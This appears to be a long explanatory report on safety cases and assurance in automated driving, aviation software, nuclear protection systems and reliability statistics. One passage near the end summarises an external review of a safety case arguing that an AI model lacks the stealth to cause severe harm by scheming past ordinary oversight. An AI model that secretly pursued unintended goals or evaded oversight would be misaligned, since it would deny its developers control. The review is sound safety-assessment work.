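The manufacturer must claim that its automated driving system is free from unreasonable safety risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley quotes several of the draft's lower-level requirements for behaviour, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events. The system must also obey traffic rules and handle what the regulation calls nominal, critical and failure situations. For a driverless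 shuttle, following a bus would be nominal, a child running into the road would be critical, and the loss of a sensor would be a failure.

None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. A proposed text for the official guidance, on GlobalAutoRegs, describes the careful human driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the comparison. A company might compare its crash rate with that of a selected group of drivers, or compare the system's behaviour with what a good driver would do in the same scene. The text does not treat either approach as better. Two shuttles could therefore be approved for the same street under different standards of competence, and an approval authority has to judge whether each standard is fair.

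The manufacturer's safety argument must describe the system and its operational design domain, which includes the places, road types, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic the system is built for. It must also contain a "safety concept" that explains how the design deals with hazards, including what the system does when a part fails.

Choosing the test scenarios is a large part of the work. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a manufacturer must explain how it found and selected its scenarios, and which measures and targets it used to decide that they cover the operational design domain and its boundaries. Foretellix sells software that measures test coverage, so it has an interest in stressing the subject, but the quoted text supports its main point. If the shuttle may not drive in snow, testing it on a dry street and in a blizzard is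 not enough, because the start of snowfall is harder to handle than either.

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The authority assesses all three together and must be satisfied that the tests give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions". A large number of miles does not meet this requirement if most were driven in easy conditions.

The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible, because a simulator that renders rain inaccurately can make a poor camera look good. An amendment that working-party experts proposed in June, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require the manufacturer to document the purpose and limits of each set of tools.

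The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers development, production and service through to the end of service, and auditors check it. This is required because engineers can write a convincing case for one version of the software and then fail to manage the safety of the next. Under the draft guidance, the authority verifies that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of its activities, defines responsibilities, gives evidence of commitment to safety, and describes how the company involves its staff.

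The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained that the January draft of the global regulation did not specify how often audits should take place or what qualifications auditors need. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case but did not make clear whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants the regulation to allow internal reviewers, as ISO 26262 does.

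After examining the case, the authority may run confirmatory tests on a track or on public roads. The global regulation leaves these tests up to each country. The scenarios are not fixed in advance, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its system to them, but the Alliance objects that this also leaves companies unsure what they will face. A failed test counts against the case, but the tests are too few to verify all of it.

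Another GlobalAutoRegs entry, *ADS* (2026), summarises a proposal by the engineering society SAE for the guidance. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during testing that involved the automated system. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

Manufacturers must still report on their vehicles after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder, and the June amendments require recorded images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

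The Alliance disputes the thresholds, pointing out that an injury needing "medical attention" might mean a plaster from a pharmacy, and that a tow truck may come for a car with one damaged sensor. Consumer Reports is more concerned about missing data. It wants US rules to require the number of miles driven under automated control, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million. This complaint is more important, because investigators can set trivial reports aside but cannot calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

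Much of the interpretation is still open. The guidance document adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, which is after Regulation 185 could enter into force. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to choosing the manoeuvre. The manufacturer may be unable to explain why such a system braked, which makes a root-cause analysis hard to write.

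### Airborne software and the case for fixed objectives

Airliner software has no equivalent document. The American industry body RTCA published the main standard, DO-178C, in 2011, and aviation authorities accept it as a way of showing that software is fit to fly. It requires developers to meet a list of objectives and keep records that prove they did, but it does not require an explicit argument that the software is safe.

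The number of objectives depends on how serious a failure could be. Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would be a minor problem, has 26. The objectives cover planning, requirements, code, testing and the control of changes, and at the higher levels a second person has to check many of the results.

The objectives can be exact. One at Level A requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The developer runs one test with both conditions true, one with only the lever pulled and one with only the wheels on the ground. The decision has the required coverage if the software allows reverse thrust in the first test and blocks it in the other two. An inspector can check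 that in minutes, and a second inspector would almost certainly agree.

That agreement is the main advantage, because the developer knows before starting what the authority will ask for, competitors face the same demands, and approval does not depend on how persuasively a company writes. The objectives also draw on decades of experience, so a new company does not have to work out for itself why untested branches of code are dangerous.

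The weakness is that nobody has to write down why meeting these objectives should make the software safe. This does little harm while the software resembles what the committee had in mind. But a neural network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few photographs can exercise nearly every line of its code and reveal almost nothing about whether it recognises a runway in fog. A developer who had to explain why code coverage was evidence of safety would have to address that gap, as the battery engineer had to address the age of the test batteries. DO-178C also starts from the requirements given to the software, so software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement can meet every objective. Other engineers therefore have to find the hazards in a separate safety assessment of the aircraft, with tools such as the brake system's fault tree.

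The carmakers' Alliance also argues for fixed criteria on the road. It supported ratification of the global regulation and calls the safety case a valuable tool, but US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether its car complies. The Alliance argues that a rule that the system "shall not cause collisions" does not meet this requirement, because no driver can overcome the physics of stopping distances. Covering every "reasonably foreseeable" situation could also require endless testing. The Alliance doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects, and it would prefer authorities to audit documents and enforce the rules after deployment instead of approving the safety case beforehand.

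Consumer Reports draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. It warns that if regulators cannot or do not examine safety cases, the cases become "unreviewed self-attestations" and the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It therefore asks for independent assessment and wants safety cases to supplement existing standards.

The Alliance is right that a fixed test is easier to apply fairly, but it concedes that researchers are still working out how to measure a competent human driver. It also quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist". A regulator cannot write a good pass/fail test for an ability that nobody can yet measure. Until someone can, a safety case at least requires the manufacturer to state what it measured and why. Where good tests do exist, such as for braking distance,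 a regulator loses nothing by requiring them as well. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, already combine performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates the absence of unreasonable risk.

### After approval

Software updates are the strongest practical reason to monitor a system after approval. A car can receive new driving software overnight, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that a single approval is poorly suited to a product that changes this way. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds a second purpose, early warning when a car on the road behaves differently from the system that passed the assessment.

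Most of the rules require some monitoring, and the UN regulations have the most detailed requirements. UL 4600 makes operational data part of the safety case itself. The defence standard, the nuclear licence conditions and the two English health standards all require organisations to act on what they learn in service. ISO 26262 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. For railways, the duty comes mainly from EN 50126, a companion standard that covers a system's whole life. The FDA's pump guidance covers the application to sell, while separate US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. DO-178C also leaves reporting in-flight failures to other aviation rules.

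Monitoring of this kind leads people to correct a design, a manual or a safety case, often weeks after the event. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation suggests that a regulator might consult national safety principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or penalise a company, which would also be after the event.

British nuclear licensing comes closest to giving the safety case a role in individual operating decisions. The licence requires each safety case to identify the limits within which the plant is safe, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum number of working backup generators. These limits become operating rules that staff must obey at all times. If a generator fails, the shift manager follows a rule that engineers derived from the safety case years earlier, rather than rereading the case itself. The rule might be to shut the reactor down within a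 set number of hours.

The operational design domain, meaning the conditions an automated car is approved for, serves a similar purpose. The system must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions, then hand over to a person or move to a safer state, such as a stop at the roadside. While a system stays within its approved conditions, no rule in any of these industries requires it or its operator to consult the safety case before choosing what to do next.

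## How much confidence can the evidence justify?

Most of these rules require evidence, but few specify how much is enough. For testing, statistics can give an exact answer. Suppose a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system must fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands (occasions when the plant needs it to act). Engineers test it in repeated simulated emergencies, and it works every time. The number of successes they need depends on how sure they want to be that the system meets the requirement.

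### Testing without a failure

Let p be the failure probability that the engineers want to rule out. A system that bad gets through one test with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is large, the run of successes means little, because an unacceptable system could easily have produced it. To claim with confidence c that the true failure probability is below p, the engineers need

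(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − c

and taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, this comes to 2,995 tests for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 29,956 for one in ten thousand. The number of tests is approximately 3 divided by p, or 4.6 divided by p for 99% confidence.

"95% confidence" means that a system exactly at the limit would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of the tests. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing, so it need not be 95%.

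The formula also assumes that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and occur in the right proportions, and that the engineers notice every failure. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which test evidence can mislead, including accidentally testing the wrong version of the software and using a faulty test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is correct. If the oracle cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, three thousand successes are not evidence that such failures are rare.

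If one test fails, the number of tests needed to support the one-in-a-thousand claim rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700, provided that nobody changes the software. But somebody normally fixes the fault, which creates a new program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to regain full confidence except another long run without failure.

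### One failure in a billion hours

A commonly quoted requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. For a system that runs continuously, hours replace tests in the formula. To show by testing that such a system meets the target, engineers need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

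Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met it, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to about 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so tests of that length would save no time.

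The two NASA researchers also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. They applied one to data from six experimental programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

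Both pairs of researchers concluded that testing complex software before use cannot demonstrate such reliability. The software may still be that reliable. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only after many had been in service.

Engineers often cite the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing one can afford. Cheaper computers have since made far more simulated testing possible. But as the number of tests grows, doubts about the test oracle start to matter more than the statistics.

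Standards bodies have responded differently to these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the aviation guidance gives no method for predicting software reliability from measures such as how often defects are found, because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

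### What engineers knew before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as who wrote the software, how simple it is and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge, called the prior, with the test results, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For engineers to conclude after the same test that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, they must have believed before testing that it had an even chance of lasting close to a million.

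A company's track record adds only limited confidence. If its methods have succeeded on all n comparable projects, and nothing else is known, the probability of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

Experts can rarely state a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, therefore consider an expert who makes a single claim. A conservative analyst can assume the worst about everything the expert left unsaid. Suppose that the expert is 99% sure that the shutdown system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of belief belongs to a system that always fails, and the probability of failure on the next demand is

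0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 99. A small doubt has ruined a strong claim.

Testing is very good at removing this kind of doubt, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 2,300 demands, which is bad but could plausibly have passed them all. Repeating the calculation with that system gives a failure probability of at most about 1 in 9,900. Without the expert's judgement, the same tests supported only 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the expert's 99% confidence, which somebody has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how well recommended development practices work, so such figures are difficult to check.

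### The Sizewell B reactor

The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, must shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini put the requirement at no more than one failure in 10 million demands, which would take 30 million failure-free tests to demonstrate directly.

The designers divided the job between two systems. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). If the two systems fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, as with the aircraft's brakes. A computer that fails once in 10,000 demands and a backup that fails once in 1,000 would together fail once in 10 million. Testing can support each system's figure separately, with about 30,000 failure-free tests for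 the computer and 3,000 for the backup. British nuclear regulators have since treated 1 in 10,000 as the best figure that anyone can justify for a computer-based safety system, so meeting a stricter requirement takes a second system of some kind.

The computer had no backup for the rarest faults. This can still be acceptable, because the risk depends on how often the fault occurs as well as on how often the protection fails. With the figures above, a fault expected once in ten years, with both systems to stop it, would go unchecked once in 100 million years. A fault expected once in 10,000 years, with only the computer to stop it, would go unchecked equally rarely.

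The nuclear inspectorate refused to let the computer system operate without an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, it wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype through to production. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a test programme planned for the second half of 1992, using a representative set of the equipment and a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Analysts also studied the code without running it, which is the subject of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. Static analysis can examine paths through the code that no test takes, and tests on real equipment can reveal faults that are invisible in the code.

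Independence between two systems is hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A backup without a computer cannot share a software bug with the primary system, but both could still be designed around the same mistake about how the reactor behaves.

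### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, which no amount of failure-free testing can do because each test covers only one input. In formal verification, engineers describe in logic what a program must do and write a proof that it does so, and a separate program checks every step of the proof. For the infusion pump, a proof that the software refuses any rate above the drug library's limit would cover every number a nurse could type.

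Such proofs can take years of expert work. The best-known one, for the operating system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years. A kernel is the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and hardware.

How much confidence a proof justifies depends on what it covers and what it assumes. Suppose engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and the program could still calculate the wrong answer without crashing. The original seL4 proof went further, showing that the kernel's C code meets its specification, but it assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct.

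In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described two problems with proofs. The first is that a proof can contain a mistake, though machine checking makes this much less likely. The more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. If a pharmacist enters a limit of 10 milligrams in the drug library instead of 1, the pump's software will enforce the wrong limit, exactly as the proof guarantees. They believed that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such case at the time. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

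### How doubt adds up

A safety case combines many claims, each with some doubt attached. Suppose that the top claim needs ten others to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If the reviewer cannot assume that the claims are independent, they can only add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the whole argument is 50%. Confidence could be as high as 95% if a single underlying mistake would make all ten claims false together. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole argument, the reviewer would need 99.5% confidence in every claim.

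Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend them for general use. Both calculations give a very low result for any large argument, almost regardless of its content.

Multiplication is still correct when each step builds on the one before. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. The company would have to detect the attack, then revise its safety case, then take the system offline. Their confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%. Adding up the doubts instead guarantees only a minimum confidence of zero, because they total 115%.

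### Looking for defeaters

The engineers can't tell from a figure such as 60% what might be wrong, so many reviewers concentrate on defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. The pump's battery alarm can illustrate them. The claim was that the alarm starts 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out, and the evidence was 200 successful discharge tests.

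- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim: on one ward, the alarm started only three minutes before the pump stopped.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the laboratory's timer ran slow.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step between them: all the test batteries were new.

In eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock and Goodenough helped to develop, confidence in a claim grows as engineers find such doubts and remove them. A survey showing that the ward's batteries are as new as those in the laboratory would remove the third doubt. If somebody then objected that the survey missed the spare batteries in the storeroom, the engineers would have to answer that too. The method is useful because it makes engineers look for what could be wrong, and people who have built an argument tend to notice whatever supports it.

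However, counting the eliminated doubts doesn't measure confidence. Removing nine out of ten doubts justifies little confidence if the tenth is serious, and the count leaves out any doubts that nobody thought of.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form for recording defeaters, which engineers often record badly or not at all. They collected 46 papers on defeaters and related kinds of documentation. Two of them independently labelled the papers' themes and reconciled their differences, and the team arrived at 16 criteria for a good record. These include how somebody found the defeater, which assumptions lie behind it and what risk remains after any fix. The form is organised around what, why, who, when, where and how.

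The team tried the card on a small drone and on a molecular program, a set of DNA strands designed to carry out logical operations. They also published twelve more cards from seven systems. The drone's safety argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detecting other aircraft more reliable. Filling in the card showed that badly calibrated sensors can worsen the combined result, because their errors reinforce one another. This is another case of the independence problem, in an argument that had relied on redundancy.

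These examples show that people can use the card in very different fields. Gohar and colleagues left user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that engineers with cards find more defeaters or make better decisions than engineers without them. A completed card can also contain gaps. The drone card records that avoidance manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late and so broke a 2-second limit, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within that limit. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

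### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have built the search for defeaters into a stricter kind of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. They introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen existing assurance cases work poorly for systems based on machine learning. It develops the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation but allows only a few kinds of argument step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing a claim about a model of the system with a claim about the system itself. Each step can have a "sideclaim" stating the conditions under which the reasoning works, which gives authors a place to put the warrant that people often leave out.

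Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, require the justification in a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Reviewers first judge whether the argument is logically sound, treating each step as valid or invalid. They also examine the defeaters and how the developers dealt with them.

Some doubts will always remain. For example, an aircraft that can tolerate two sensor faults might suffer three. The developers have to record these doubts and show that the risk from them is negligible, or small enough to manage. The number of doubts can matter as well as their size. Ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

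Assurance 2.0 also weighs individual pieces of evidence by comparing how likely each would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. In a worked example with invented numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine software that passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it is not. A pass is only about three times as likely for correct software as for incorrect software, so the tests are rather weak evidence. Software that passes still has a calculated 99.5% probability of being correct, because the example assumed a probability of about 98.5% before testing. Anyone who saw only the final figure might credit the tests with confidence that existed before they were run.

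### The dispute over numbers

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer rather than controlled experiments or historical studies. When Graydon and Holloway changed details of these examples, they often got implausible answers.

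One example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers eliminated each hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

They also showed how averaging can hide a weakness. If nineteen of an argument's twenty parts are strong, the average stays high even when the twentieth is nearly worthless. The average also depends on how the author divides the argument. Two claims held with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

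Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from using one number to judge every aspect of an argument. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge soundness first and would reject an argument with a worthless part before calculating an average. For the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives 76.5% confidence in safety at the original setting and 0.009% at the extreme one, which is much more sensible. They call the splitting example contrived, because someone who divided a test campaign into ten parts would have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

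In their new method, published in the same report, the formula depends on why there are several claims. If the claims cover different hazards, the method takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. If two techniques check the same thing, it multiplies the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident from testing and 90% confident from static analysis that a program contains no unreachable code has doubts of 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%. Combined confidence is then 99.5%, as long as the two techniques would fail independently.

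In the same example, if the reviewer is only 90% sure that the methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the static analysis found nothing wrong. The formula assigns zero confidence to the case where the methods are related, although the tests would still count for something in that case.

The reply deals with the most absurd counterexamples, but it depends on reviewers rejecting weak claims before the calculation starts, and reviewers make mistakes. If they miss a weak claim, the average can still hide it. The reply does not answer Graydon and Holloway's main objection either, because Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples rather than a trial. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few practitioners in published surveys and interviews were enthusiastic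 about quantitative methods. They recommend numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort is worthwhile, which is easier to defend than using a percentage to approve a system.

Even a rough number can expose a claim that is too good to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that allows for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Suppose that a safety case supports a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the reviewers are 99% confident in the case, and the rate would be one in 100,000 if the case were wrong. The overall rate is then

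0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in 10 million. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the argument, so improving the system's claimed reliability to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

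## Who writes and reviews the argument, and can software do either?

If most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, safety depends heavily on the people who write and check it. They usually include the developer's safety engineers, an accountable owner, an independent assessor and a regulator.

### Who signs, and who can refuse

The developer's safety engineers write the argument because they know the system best. They sign the analyses and the safety case report as authors, and they can refuse to sign a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Such a refusal is usually only a warning, but the English health IT standards make it a veto by requiring the clinical safety officer's approval.

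The accountable owner is the person or organisation that answers for the risk, such as the accountable person in British defence or the licence holder at a nuclear site. The owner signs to accept the risk, and can send the case back for more work or refuse to put the system into service.

An independent assessor who did not help build the system checks the case. The assessor signs a report and can refuse to endorse the case, but somebody else usually makes the final decision. The assessor therefore needs protection from the project's managers. *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II* (Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues) describes how NASA provides this protection for software on its most prominent missions. The checking team is technically, managerially and financially independent and reports to NASA's safety office, so a project manager who dislikes the findings can't cut the team's budget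 or tell it what to examine.

The regulator signs a licence, certificate or consent, and can refuse permission to operate. The developer or operator remains responsible for the safety claim after approval. Kelly points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, so a regulator has to judge the system largely through the developer's own argument.

Not every industry has all four roles, and having them does not guarantee that errors will be caught. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser and a customer to check it, but serious errors remained.

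### How to review a safety case

The GSN standard includes Kelly's four-stage review procedure: understand the argument, check its syntax, check that it is complete and clear enough to judge, and then try to defeat it. Each stage takes more knowledge and effort than the one before.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the case, the company claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in total, and had little contact with the company.

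To understand an argument, the reviewer finds the main claim, the reasons for it and the evidence supporting them, and marks any unclear link. This can be slow. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may comment only on its presentation.

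The six reviewers read DeepMind's case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They then asked which decision the case supported, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research. The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

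Checking the form is more mechanical. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. In the infusion pump's argument, a reviewer checking only the form would find the undeveloped Goal 5.4 but not the missing discussion of a fourth safeguard.

The reviewer next asks, for each inference, whether the lower claims would establish the one above if they were true. Two members of the team each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, listed the defeaters they found, and criticised each other's lists.

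One step in the argument is that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone less skilled. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's loss is well below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, but they show how much damage a single change can do once it has passed the ordinary checks.

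Sound evidence can still be too weak to support the claim a safety case needs. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacks expert stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They considered quantifying this support, as Assurance 2.0 allows, but decided that the numbers would be too subjective. The two people who tried it found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, though they had no direct use for the results.

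Missing hazards are harder to find, because the reviewer has no text to check. The team recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis, and then compare the two. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. In one, they argued that tests of a model can't justify deployment without evidence about the company's processes.

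Published safety cases give reviewers few examples of counter-evidence to learn from. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. The search often found partial cases that mentioned none, and it yielded six arguments from ten papers, including some of the researchers' own work on small drones.

Finally, the reviewer records each finding and the part of the argument it affects. The developer can then repair the argument, supply more evidence, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind's reviewers had only one round of this exchange. They say that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing risk analysis and system description before spending more time on it.

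### What reviewers find and miss

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied how common bad reasoning is in real safety cases. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. These covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and air traffic management across Europe. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked what they thought was faulty reasoning, and agreed on a final list.

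| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European air traffic | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The final list for the waste store is shorter than reviewer A's because the two reviewers later agreed that one of the three supposed fallacies was valid reasoning.

Many of the fallacies were simple. The vertical spacing case claimed there was enough direct evidence that the pilots' training design was valid, and gave four reasons. Three of them were only that someone had specified part of the training, which doesn't show that the specification was good. The European air traffic case argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

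Only 8 of the 45 fallacies appeared on both reviewers' lists. Part of the difference comes from how they marked repeated errors. Fifteen of the 29 entries for the vertical spacing case were the same faulty inference, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. They also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. Each found two examples in that case, and all four were different.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and counting the tags in the next. If one reviewer finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

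n₁ × n₂ / m

For the European air traffic case, the estimate is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws, six more than the two reviewers found between them. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both reviewers are likely to spot the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments, not the systems, so their results do not show that any of the three systems was unsafe. Both air traffic cases were also preliminary. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not measure what share of the flaws each reviewer caught. To partly answer that question, they planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would review arguments containing known fallacies. The trials would use a list of 33 fallacies, sorted by the kind of argument in which they appear. One of them is arguing from ignorance, as when an author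 claims to have identified every hazard because nobody has evidence of another.

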